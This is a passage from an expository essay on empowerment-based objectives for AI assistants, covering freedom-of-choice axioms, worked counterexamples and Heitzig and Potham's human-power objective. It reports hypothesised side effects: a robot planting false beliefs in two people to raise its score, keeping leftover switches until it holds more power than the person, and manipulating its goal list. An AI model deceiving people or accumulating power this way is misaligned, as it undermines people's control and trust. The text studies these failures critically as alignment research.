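| Only the first | 2.00 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Both | 1.24 bits | 1.24 bits |

Each neighbour does better with an assistant, whatever the other does. When both have one, most of the advantage disappears, and each gains only 0.12 bits compared with neither having one. Stronger assistants would hardly help, since neither neighbour's empowerment could exceed 1.29 bits. If the assistants cost anything to run, both people might be better off without them. A neighbour who can't afford one loses half of her empowerment, even if no one intends to harm her.

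The formula leaves out bargaining. Real neighbours can agree on when each of them uses the drive, but the stronger party may see little reason to. When the two agents joined by a tendon cooperated, each usually had less empowerment than a strong agent that held the other down.

In an extreme case of unequal service from the same paper, 99 agents in a simulated flock of 100 maximised the empowerment of one leader. They lined up in the same direction, and the leader moved the opposite way. The leader's empowerment rose, and the others gave up their freedom to choose a direction. Helpers that do this are following their objective, but people who moved with the flock would lose that freedom too.

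Differences in strength between people would come partly from money. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish whether a person has access to AI agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many she can run. The number matters separately because many agents can pursue a task along several routes at once. Different people's agents also compete directly, so a negotiation that once depended on two people may come to depend on whose agent is better. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that the side with the weaker agent predictably loses such negotiations, and warns that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents.

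Both works also describe the opposite possibility. An assistant that fills in forms and identifies the benefits a person is entitled to is most useful to people who could never afford a lawyer or an accountant. Agents might also weaken online platforms' hold over their users. Like freeing the user by stepping aside, much of this help takes nothing from anyone else.

Scarce goods are different because more skilled assistants can't create more of them. If a clinic has ten appointments left, an assistant that books one for its user takes it from someone else. An assistant with a joint objective might leave the slot for a sicker patient, but this creates a problem of *stability under competition*. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent that respects a shared resource is quickly "out-extracted" by others that don't, and concludes that the limits have to come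 from rules that bind all of them.

The results of experiments on crowding are less clear. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models choose repeatedly between using a shared resource and holding back. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of them, a mix of models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than agents that decided by tossing a weighted coin. But Johnson had weighted the coin to match the capacity, which the other agents did not know.

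The claim that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails also needs care. When the resource had room for only one agent, it was overloaded in 91.5 per cent of rounds, and the most successful group won 84.2 per cent of the time. The scoring counts holding back from an overloaded resource as a win, so at least nine in ten of those wins must have come from staying away. None of these models was trying to widen anyone's options. The experiment is evidence that separate agents can crowd a scarce resource, but it provides little evidence about whether some users' agents would capture it.

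People also adjust to the machines around them. In experiments with 480 participants, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that people sharing two roads with AI agents increasingly took the road the agents avoided. Total costs fell, but people and agents did not bear them equally. An improvement in the total, like one in the joint objective's sum, can therefore hide a transfer from one group to another.

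*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes caps on allocations, or priority queues, for cases where the agents of well-resourced users keep taking all the appointments. Either would protect the patient who has no assistant better than relying on other patients' assistants to care about bystanders, because neither depends on how those assistants were trained. But either would also give whoever runs the booking platform the power to decide who waits, and patients are protected from domination only if they can challenge that decision.

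## Why having more options can leave a person unable to get what they want

An assistant that maximises one person's options can reduce those of bystanders. It can also fail that person by giving her options she has no use for. Suppose a robot can either clear her way to the kitchen and the garden or connect her television to forty channels. If she wants tea, the channels don't help, but a robot that counts options would choose them because they add forty options rather than two. Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether more options mean more freedom, and one of their results applies directly to empowerment.

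### How three mild assumptions lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to tell which of two menus offers a person more freedom, where a menu is a set of things from which she can pick one. They were interested in the value of freedom itself, whatever else it helps her to achieve. They proposed three axioms:

1. All menus with one item offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
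2. A menu with two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those items.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an item they share.

They proved that only one ranking satisfies all three, which is to count the items. They themselves called this principle naive.

The proof starts with two menus of the same size, say {tea, garden} and {bath, radio}. By the first axiom, tea alone offers as much freedom as a bath alone. By the third axiom, they remain equal when the garden is added to both, so {tea, garden} offers as much freedom as {bath, garden}. The garden alone and the radio alone are also equal, so adding the bath to both shows that {bath, garden} offers as much freedom as {bath, radio}. The two original menus therefore offer equal freedom, and similar steps work for any two menus of the same size.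 The second axiom ranks a menu of two above a menu of one, and adding items to both extends this to larger menus, so the ranking depends only on the number of items.

*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) weakens the axioms to find out which matters most. If the second says only that an extra item never reduces freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus are equal. If the third also covers only adding items and not removing them, a ranking can count items up to some ceiling and ignore the rest. None of these rankings depends on what the items are. The main cause of this is therefore the first axiom, which Pattanaik and Xu named "Indifference Between No-choice Situations" (van Hees, *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*).

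When results are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so it ranks menus in the same order as counting does. A designer who adopts empowerment therefore accepts all three axioms.

### Worthless options and near-duplicates

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. He argued that if a person prefers tea to a cold bath, a menu of only tea gives her more freedom than a menu of only a cold bath. By the same reasoning, if tea is already on the menu, adding a cold bath she would never take gives her little or no extra freedom, although the second axiom requires an increase.

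The third axiom gives the wrong result when options are nearly the same. A menu with only tea in a red mug ties with a menu with only the garden, because each has one item. If tea in a blue mug is added to both, they still tie under the axiom, even though the first menu now offers tea in either of two mugs and the second offers tea or the garden. Foster cites a proposal by Klemisch-Ahlert to look at how different the options are instead of how many there are.

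Sen also objected to judging a menu only by its best item, as standard economics does. By that measure, a person who loses every option except the one she would have chosen is no worse off. In *Freedom of Choice* (1987), a lecture he gave before Pattanaik and Xu published their theorem, he argued that the crucial issue is "Choice of what?" Two people may own identical bicycles, but if one is disabled, they may not be equally able to get about. Sen held that freedom should be measured by what people are able to do and be, which means somebody has to judge how much each ability is worth. He saw "no real way of escaping" that judgement, which goal-agnostic assistance is meant to avoid.

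Foster partly defends counting by pointing out that the theorem describes what remains when nobody knows anything about which items are better, so ignoring quality is hardly a fault there. But an assistant usually knows something about which items are better. Foster considers a person who has several possible preferences and may end up acting on any of them. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every one of those preferences, its best item is at least as good as the other menu's best item. If the woman might want tea or might want the garden, but would never choose television over either, then access to the kitchen and the garden gives her more freedom than forty channels.

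Foster also describes a method by Kenneth Arrow that gives each possible preference a probability and takes the average value of a menu's best item. If every ordering of the items is equally likely, this method can amount to counting the items. Counting therefore suits a person who is as likely to prefer any one thing as any other. Myers and colleagues needed a similar assumption for their theorem about a person's reward.

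### Seven switches or four doors

Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig formalised the worry about useless options with counterexamples in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Claude, Anthropic's language model, carried out the derivations. The three researchers take responsibility for them, and the counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

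A person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, and each room holds one thing she might want. She also has a board of seven switches that affect nothing she cares about. She has three moves. The robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

If the switches work, each move flips one of the seven or changes nothing, so it has eight possible results. Three moves give $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors work, she can enter any of the four rooms on her first, second or third move and stay there, or remain in the hall throughout. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment therefore connects the switches, and she cannot enter any of the rooms.

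These figures count whole histories, but the robot would make the same choice under the original definition, which counts only final states. Three moves can leave the switches in 64 settings (6 bits), while the doors allow five final positions (2.32 bits).

With $m$ switches, $N$ goals and $T$ moves, the two scores are

$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{switches}}=T\log_2(m+1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathfrak{E}_{\text{doors}}=\log_2(NT+1)$$

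The switches score higher than the doors whenever there are more switches than goals. The gap also widens with time. Over ten moves, the same seven switches are worth 30 bits and the doors 5.36.

Unlike the keystroke log, the switches give her real influence. Her measured influence is correct, so better measurement would not change what the robot does. A designer could leave the switches out of the states that the robot counts, but only if they knew that she doesn't care about them.

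The example depends on the robot having to choose between connecting the doors and connecting the switches. If it could connect both, it would, because that would score higher than either alone. But a real robot has limited time, money and space, so it often has to choose, and many of the things it could give a person influence over are of no use to that person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies.

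*Effective* empowerment measures her situation correctly here, as long as she keeps trying to reach her goal. If only the switches work, trying a door changes nothing, so her effective empowerment is zero. If the doors work, it is 2 bits, because that is how much someone who did not know which of the four rooms she wanted would learn from seeing which one she enters. But if she gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random, her effective empowerment could reach 9 bits.

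### When every request delivers something else

One way to repair the objective would be to reward only influence that depends on what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a quantity of this kind, called *goal revelation*, as the information that events give an observer about which goal she was pursuing:

$$I(G;\xi)=H(G)-H(G\mid\xi)$$

$G$ is her goal and $\xi$ is the trajectory, the sequence of states that follows. $H(G)$ is the observer's uncertainty about her goal beforehand, and $H(G\mid\xi)$ is the uncertainty that remains after watching the trajectory. In the hall, goal revelation is zero with the switches and 2 bits with the doors, so a robot that maximised goal revelation would connect the doors.

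It fails in a different example. Suppose the woman has one button for tea and another for opening the garden door, and is equally likely to want either. She presses the button for the one she wants, and it works nine times out of ten. Otherwise nothing happens. The observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which she wants and resolves it nine times out of ten, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

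Now someone swaps the wires, so the garden door opens when she asks for tea and the kettle boils when she asks for the garden. Her success rate falls from 90 per cent to zero, but an observer who knows about the swap can still tell what she wanted nine times out of ten, so goal revelation remains 0.9 bits.

This can happen in more ways when there are more goals. Four requests can be matched one-to-one with four outcomes in 24 ways, all with the same goal revelation. Only one of these gives her what she asks for every time, and nine never give her what she asks for.

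The counterexample assumes that a person keeps pressing whichever button used to give her what she wants, even after the swap. That is unrealistic with two buttons, because she would soon notice and press the other one, but less so with hundreds of controls or with requests she makes only once. In any case, if the wiring goes wrong, a robot rewarded for goal revelation has no reason to correct it.

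### Why the guarantees run in one direction

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that these measures always come in the same order:

$$B\;\le\;I(G;\xi)\;\le\;I(A\to\xi)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}$$

$B$ is a lower bound on goal revelation, calculated from the person's chance of attaining each goal if she pursues it. $I(A\to\xi)$ is her effective empowerment, as it appears to someone who does not know her goal. The arrow means it counts only the effect of her actions on later states, because she also reacts to what has already happened. The last term is her empowerment.

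A person's effective empowerment cannot exceed her empowerment, because empowerment is the most influence she could have under any behaviour, including her actual behaviour. Goal revelation cannot exceed effective empowerment, because her goal affects the world only through her actions. If she acts partly at random, some of her influence is unrelated to her goal, and goal revelation is lower than effective empowerment by that amount.

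The minimum $B$ comes from imagining an observer who watches what happens and guesses that she wanted whatever she got. If she usually gets what she wants, the guess is usually right. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the rate of wrong guesses into a limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. In the simplest case there are $N$ equally likely goals, no outcome satisfies more than one of them, and her average success rate is $p$. Then

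$$B=\log_2 N-h(p)-(1-p)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(p)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether an event with probability $p$ will happen. With four goals, $B$ is 2 bits if she always succeeds, 1.37 bits if she succeeds 90 per cent of the time and 0.21 bits if she succeeds half the time. At 25 per cent or less it is zero, because the observer could do as well by guessing at random. More generally, $B$ rises with individual power, the measure of how many goals a person could attain that *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes.

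The table gives all four quantities in bits for both examples. The figures for the buttons apply when she presses once and can do nothing else.

| Situation | Success rate | $B$ | Goal revelation | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches work | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Doors work | 100% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.70 |
| Buttons wired correctly | 90% | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
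| Buttons swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If a person reliably attains whichever goal she pursues, different goals must lead to different outcomes, so her actions must affect what happens and she must have some empowerment. But she can have empowerment and still not get what she wants, because she may control only things she doesn't care about, or her actions may reliably produce the wrong outcome. Empowerment is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reliably getting what she wants, which makes it more useful as a warning when it is low than as a target to maximise. For example, if she has only 1 bit of empowerment and is equally likely to want any of four things, she cannot succeed more than about 81 per cent of the time.

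Even in the direction that works, the guarantee covers only the goals on the robot's list, over a fixed period, in a world that everyone can fully observe. It is also about the robot's model of the person, so it applies to the person herself only as far as that model is accurate.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derived a version that a company could calculate from records of a system in use. It uses how often users attained the goal they were pursuing and how many goals on the list an average interaction satisfied, whether or not the user wanted them. If there are ten goals and an average interaction satisfies two, a user would succeed 20 per cent of the time by luck. If users actually succeed 80 per cent of the time, goal revelation is at least 1.2 bits. If their success rate later falls to 20 per cent, that minimum drops to zero, which would be a sign that they were losing power over the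 system.

But if success falls to zero, the minimum rises back to 0.32 bits, because consistently missing the user's goal also reveals something about it. Anyone monitoring the system would therefore have to check that users succeed more often than chance, and someone must label which goal each user was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system on this figure, because rewarding the system for it would make the measurement unreliable.

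### Fifty thousand random states

The two counterexamples prove that the gaps can be large, but not that they usually are. To compare the measures in less contrived cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Any of these outcomes might be her goal, and she took the action most likely to produce it.

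The chain held in all 50,000 states. On average, a state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a guaranteed minimum of 0.274 bits. Each environment had 50 states. The state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and the state with the most goal revelation also had the highest guaranteed minimum in 41.8 per cent.

The paper compares this agreement to a coin flip, which understates it, because two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2 per cent of the time. Where the measures disagreed, they were usually close. On average, the state with the most goal revelation ranked at the 98th percentile for empowerment. The paper does not report how well the person does in the state with the most empowerment, although that is the state an empowerment maximiser would choose.

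The simulation also leaves out both of the problems in the counterexamples. It had no useless switches, because every outcome was something the person might want, and no crossed wires. Even so, the measures agreed less as the environments grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes, which is still far fewer of each than a house has.

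The simulated states were random, which matters for *stability under optimisation*. A weak assistant that can only choose among fifty ready-made rooms will probably choose a reasonable one, but a more capable assistant can design the room. Once all four doors work, it can gain little more from them, but it can always add switches. Over three moves, 15 switches give 12 bits of empowerment and 63 give 18. The harder an assistant maximises raw empowerment, the more of its effort will go into influence that nobody wants, and it may remove something useful to make room for it. Raw empowerment is therefore unstable under optimisation even when the assistant measures it perfectly.

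Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that any guarantee about the power people keep must start from whether they can attain their goals. They do not claim that attainment, goal revelation or empowerment is a safe objective by itself. A robot that maximises a person's ability to attain goals needs a list of goals to count, and it could raise its score by influencing which goals are on the list. They leave that problem to a companion manuscript on what each measure rewards when a robot maximises it.

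## An objective built on what people can achieve

The robot in the hall would have connected the doors if its designers had scored it on what the person could achieve. Heitzig and Potham (2025) had already proposed such a score in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and they revised its theory a year later in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. Jobst Heitzig works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and Ram Potham is an independent researcher. They want one number that covers everyone the robot affects, now and later. They expect that maximising it will lead the robot to accept correction and follow social norms, habits that other designers add separately.

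The robot needs a model of the world that gives the probabilities of what can happen next, and a model of how each person would act if she had a given goal. It never forms a belief about which goal she has. A goal is a set of states, such as all those in which she is in the garden. Together, the goals must cover every state of the world, so that whatever happens is something a person might have wanted.

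### From one goal to one person's power

The first step is *goal-attainment capability*, the discounted probability that a person would reach a given goal if she pursued it. For person $h$, goal $g$ and state $s$,

$$C_h^g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s\\ 0 & \text{if everything ends in } s \text{ without } g\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

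Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount for delay. The average assumes that she pursues $g$ while the robot and everyone else behave as the robot's model predicts. With an 80 per cent chance of reaching a garden three steps away and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, her capability is $0.99^3\times 0.8\approx 0.78$.

Heitzig and Potham started from six axioms. Among other things, a person's capability to reach a goal must depend only on what would probably happen if she pursued it, and must be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. Many formulas satisfy all six axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

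*Individual power* combines her capabilities for all the goals on the list into a number of bits:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The axioms for this step are stricter. Relabelling the goals, or adding one she can't reach, must not change her power. Shifting capability from a harder goal to an easier one must increase it. If she plays two unrelated games at once, her power must be the sum of her power in each. With a few technical conditions, these axioms allow only the formula above, with an exponent $\zeta$ greater than 1.

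The exponent sets how much reliability matters. If she can attain either of two goals with certainty, she has $\log_2(1+1)=1$ bit. If she can attain any of four goals, but each only half the time, an exponent of 2 gives $4\times 0.5^2=1$, which is 0 bits. Four unreliable options are then worth no more than a single certain outcome. (These examples, like several of Heitzig and Potham's own, leave out the goal that the present state already satisfies.)

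They prefer an exponent of 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. A person has $\log_2 k$ bits if she can choose freely among $k$ outcomes, and zero if she faces one fixed outcome. With an exponent of 2, she has $-\log_2 k$ bits if a fair lottery picks one of the $k$ outcomes whatever she does.

This property is neat, but symmetry does not justify the exponent's practical effects. Suppose a robot can either make tea and the garden each available with 70 per cent reliability, or make tea certain and lock the garden for good. The first arrangement has a sum of $0.7^2+0.7^2=0.98$, which scores slightly less than 0 bits, and the second scores exactly 0. The robot therefore slightly prefers the second. If the woman is equally likely to want either tea or the garden, locking the garden reduces her chance of getting what she wants from 70 per cent to 50.

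### Sharing power among people

The next formula turns everyone's individual power into one total for the present moment:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

The axioms behind the objective treat all people alike, and a person with unlimited power adds nothing to the total. The axioms also require the total to rise when power shifts from a stronger person to a weaker one. The parameter $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula favours weaker people, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 1 in the first version.

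With $\xi=1$, two people who have 1 bit each contribute a half each to the sum, so the total is $-\log_2 1=0$. If the robot reduces one of them to 0 bits, leaving that person no choice, that person contributes 1. The other still contributes a positive amount, however powerful she becomes, so the total is below 0 and no finite gain to her can make up for the loss.

If two people could have either 3 options each, or 16 for one and 1 for the other, the joint objective that Yang and colleagues tested would favour the unequal arrangement. Heitzig and Potham's formula favours the equal one, scoring it at 0.58 and the unequal one at −0.09.

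The protection weakens with more people. If three people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. The robot could take one of them down to 0 bits and raise the other two above 2 bits each, which brings the sum below 1.5 and so increases the total. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to as many as $2^{\xi}-1$ others cannot outweigh the loss of one person's last bit. That is one other person when $\xi$ is 1 and three when it is 2. Protecting everyone in a town of a million would take a $\xi$ of about 20. At that setting, someone with one bit less than her neighbour counts about a million times as much, so the robot would attend almost entirely to the weakest.

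The formula works for a fixed group of people. Adding a newborn to the sum would lower the total, however powerful that person became, and removing someone who died would raise it. Heitzig and Potham expect such problems, and disputes over who counts as human, when the robot affects very large populations.

The formula also determines how the robot would divide a resource such as money. If each unit of money buys a person the outcome they want in one more independent yes-or-no decision, it adds one bit, and the robot divides the money equally. The robot also divides it equally if each further unit adds less than the one before.

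The result can change if a resource is nearly useless in small amounts and disproportionately useful in larger ones. In an example from the supplement to the first version, a share $m$ of one unit gives a person $m^2$ bits. Half a unit is worth only a quarter of a bit, so the robot gives the whole unit to one person. But with $\xi=1$, it will never leave one of two people with 0 bits if an equal split would give both at least 1 bit.

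### Power later and power by luck

A robot that looked only at the present would give people power today at the cost of tomorrow. The long-term score therefore combines the totals for all future moments, and then averages over the ways the future might go:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right]$$

The parameter $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount for the future. $\eta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises an uneven supply of power over time, and $\rho$ sets how strongly it penalises uncertainty.

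At both steps, the axioms allow a formula that rewards unevenness, penalises it or is neutral about it. Heitzig and Potham chose to penalise it both times because they wanted a cautious robot.

The resulting objective is very cautious. Suppose there is only one person, all three parameters ($\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$) are 1, and there is no discounting. Two days with 2 bits of power each then score higher than one day with 1 bit followed by a day with any finite amount. One certain bit scores higher than a fair coin toss between 0 bits and any finite amount. If the decision were left to it, a robot with this objective would turn down many of the gambles people take when they start businesses or emigrate.

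### Why the robot does not always take the best action

The robot uses the long-term score to choose its actions, but it doesn't simply take the one with the highest score. It takes each action with a probability that rises with its score:

$$\pi_r(a)\;\propto\;2^{\beta_r Q(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the long-term score, in bits, that the robot expects after action $a$. The robot is more likely to choose actions with higher scores, which Heitzig and Potham call soft maximisation. In the first version's simulation they set $\beta_r$ to 5, which makes the robot $2^5=32$ times as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher.

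Their reason for adding some randomness is that the score will be wrong in places, because the robot's model of the world contains errors and the formulas almost certainly miss some part of what power means to people. A robot that always took the top-scoring action would seek out the states where the score and people's real power differ most. Randomness also lets the robot explore and improve its model.

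Soft maximisation protects against errors in the score less than it seems to. When $\beta_r$ is 5, an action that mistakenly appears 4 bits better than a useful one is $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as likely to be chosen. Soft maximisation therefore reduces the effect of small errors but barely reduces that of large ones, which a capable system is more likely to find. Its randomness only delays the loss of *stability under optimisation*.

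Randomness also has a drawback. If the robot has one good action and a thousand others that are each one bit worse, it will take the good one only about 3 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that comes across switches, some of which would destroy the world. It may press one of those, because it gives every action some probability. They suggest that the robot should plan as if it will make many mistakes, then act with a higher $\beta_r$ so that it makes fewer.

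### How many options to offer

A robot that maximises empowerment offers as many distinct options as it can. Heitzig and Potham's robot offers fewer, because it takes into account that people choose badly when they have many options.

Suppose each of $k$ options leads to a different goal. The person is Boltzmann-rational, as in Myers's theorem, so she gives the option she wants a weight of $e^{\beta}$ and every other option a weight of 1. The chance that she picks the right one is

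$$C=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

and her individual power is $\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2 C$. Adding options increases the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^{\beta}+k-1=\zeta k$, so the best menu size is

$$k^*=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta=3$ and $\zeta=2$, this is about 19. The table shows how her power rises and falls around that number.

| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one she wants | Individual power |
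|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |
| 400 | 5% | −0.12 bits |

Under this objective, a menu of 400 options is worth less than no choice at all. This is a clear improvement on empowerment, which would rank the menu first.

Even with the best menu, she picks the wrong item 47 per cent of the time, which most designers would consider bad design. A higher exponent makes the best menu shorter. With $\zeta=4$, the robot offers about six options and she gets the one she wants 80 per cent of the time. The exponent of 2 is chosen for symmetry, but it also determines how many mistakes the robot will let people make for the sake of variety.

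### Asking once more before obeying

People also give wrong orders. Suppose a woman wants the robot to do either A or B, and each time she states her wish she says the wrong one with probability $\varepsilon$. The robot can commit in advance to act only after $k$ matching requests, meaning one order and $k-1$ confirmations. Each request takes one time step, and if two of them don't match, the process starts again. Her capability for either goal is then

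$$C=\frac{\gamma_h^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^{k}\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^k-\varepsilon^k\big)}$$

The numerator is the discounted chance that she gets every request right in the first round. The denominator adds the chance of succeeding in a later round after a mismatch. The term $\varepsilon^k$ is the chance that she makes the same mistake every time, in which case the robot does the wrong thing.

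With an error rate of 10 per cent and a discount of 0.99, her capability is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. The robot therefore asks her to confirm once and then obeys. It has to obey eventually, or her capability for both goals would be zero. A robot maximising channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since capacity does not account for her mistakes.

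The first version of the theory gave two confirmations for the same figures. Its formula did not discount the last, successful round, so it penalised extra confirmations less. The number also depends on her patience. With a discount factor of 0.999, the robot also asks for two confirmations under the revised formula. A very high error rate reduces the number again, because she would often fail to confirm a correct order.

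All these figures are for a robot that counts only her power at the moment of deciding. A far-sighted robot would ask more often, because both A and B stay available to her until it acts. A stronger form of the same effect kept the lunar lander hovering. Heitzig and Potham do not calculate how many times such a robot would ask.

### A key, a door and one simulated person

Heitzig and Potham tested the first version in a small gridworld. A simulated person's goal was to reach a green square behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot could fetch a key but had no information about which square was her goal. Its list of possible goals included every open square.

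The computer first learned how the person would behave for each possible goal, then trained the robot by trial and error to raise her long-term power. In all five training runs, each with a different random seed, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way, although nobody had given it a reward for any of these steps.

The experiment shows that a computer can learn to pursue the objective in a very small world, but it provides little evidence that this objective is better than earlier ones. Because every open cell was a possible goal, the robot's score was close to a count of the cells the person could reach, and the helpers that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained in 2021 had already learned to open doors using such a count. The experiment had only one person and one door, so it could not test how the robot handles inequality or deception. *A Fair Objective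 for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* leaves experiments to a companion paper.

### False beliefs, withheld pills and leftover switches

Heitzig and Potham list several side effects of their own objective, the most troubling of which involves lying. The first version works through small examples.

Two people each decide whether to insist or give way. If both insist, each reaches her goal one time in six. If one insists and the other gives way, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds one time in three. If both give way, each succeeds three times in four. Each person therefore does best by choosing the opposite of what she expects the other to do. When their beliefs about each other are correct, one insists and the other gives way.

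The robot can do better by making each person believe, falsely, that the other will insist, so that both give way. With $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$, each person adds $1/C^2$ to the sum inside the total. With correct beliefs, the sum is $1+9=10$ and the total is −3.32 bits. With false beliefs, the sum is $2\times 1.78=3.56$ and the total is −1.83 bits, about 1.5 bits higher. The lie raises the chance of the person who would have given way anyway from 33 to 75 per cent, and lowers the other's from 100 to 75 per cent.

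Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases the total. As a possible remedy, they suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot predicts. Without the penalty, the robot would have a reason to stop the two people from sharing what they know, and both might score well on what they can achieve even though the robot, in effect, decided what each of them did.

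In another example, the robot can give a woman a pill that would put her in a permanent coma. Having the pill gives her one more option, but taking it ends nearly all the others. Suppose that without the pill her power is equivalent to being able to achieve 100 goals with certainty, and the robot's discount factor is 0.99. The robot then gives her the pill only if it estimates that her chance of taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. If her power were equivalent to only 10 goals, the robot would accept a chance of about one in ten thousand, because she would have less to lose.

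Few people would object to this for a coma pill. But the same calculation applies to strong painkillers or a motorcycle, and the robot makes it for her, using its own prediction of what she would do. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to be stricter still about means of harming other people, because the formula penalises unequal power.

The robot might also become more powerful than the people it serves without trying to. In the third example, it opens a series of boxes of switches, each controlling a different part of the world. A person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box, and only the robot can read the rest. It hands over the switches she can read at once, because that increases her power. It keeps the others, because she can't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box has ten switches and she can read four, after a hundred boxes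 she controls 400 and the robot controls 600.

In a variant, the next box appears only after the robot has flipped all its leftover switches, so it uses that power as well as holding it. The revised paper gives a more realistic example, in which a robot does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand.

Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this is a problem as long as people's power keeps growing too. It is a problem if any of the robot's 600 switches can undo what hers do. The formula has no term for the robot's own power, so nothing in it maintains a *stable balance of power*. Heitzig and Potham propose an optional safeguard, in which the robot plans as if there were a small chance that it will break down or start reducing people's power. Planning for the second possibility would give the robot a reason to leave some boxes closed, but neither paper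 tests this.

### What the score depends on

Individual power is the same as empowerment when a person makes a single choice, every action has one certain result, she never makes mistakes, and each outcome is a separate goal. Most of the improvement on empowerment therefore comes from the list of goals and the model of the person, both of which someone has to supply.

The television example from the previous section shows how much the robot's choice depends on the list of goals. If the list has a single entry for watching television, channels after the first add nothing. If each of forty channels has its own entry, the channels are worth 5.3 bits and the kitchen and garden only 1 bit, so the robot connects the television. The axioms don't determine which list is better, because they treat all goals alike.

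Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, so that the robot needs no data about any individual. They acknowledge that a list may divide some goals more finely than others, which leaves room for manipulation. In an appendix they consider avoiding the choice by making every state of the world a goal. This removes the designer's discretion, but it also treats every setting of the useless switchboard as something a person might want, so the robot is again counting options.

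The model of the person matters just as much. For people who make mistakes between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the time, the first version suggests values of $\beta$ from 3 to 7. Over that range, the best menu grows from 19 options to about 1,100. The model also has to include what people expect of each other. A robot that knows people drive on the right and expect others to do the same will drive on the right too, because that prevents collisions. If its model of local expectations is wrong, the same reasoning will lead it to drive into oncoming traffic.

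A particular danger is that the robot's model of people overestimates how well they can use what it gives them. The robot's score then rises even though nobody gains anything. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce such "convenient" but inaccurate models, and they call for independent researchers to attack the whole approach.

The model's equations sometimes have more than one solution. In an example from the first version, a person with two possible actions chooses the better one 52 per cent of the time in one solution, 59 per cent in another and 72 per cent in the third. Each solution is self-consistent, because a person who expects to choose well later has more reason to choose well now. The revised theory avoids this problem by assuming that no state of the world ever recurs.

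The theorems are sound but narrow in scope. Some show which formulas satisfy the axioms. Others describe tiny games with a single person, including the results on menus, confirmation, binding commitments and buttons that pause or destroy the robot. For resource sharing, self-harm, deception and the robot's own power, the revised paper offers hypotheses "without formal analysis", supported by the worked examples in the first version. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to teach people skills and settle conflicts fairly, but they call this an intuition. The first version stated that the robot would "not disempower humans (by definition)", but the definition could guarantee this only for power as the robot measures it, and the revised list of expected behaviours omits the claim.

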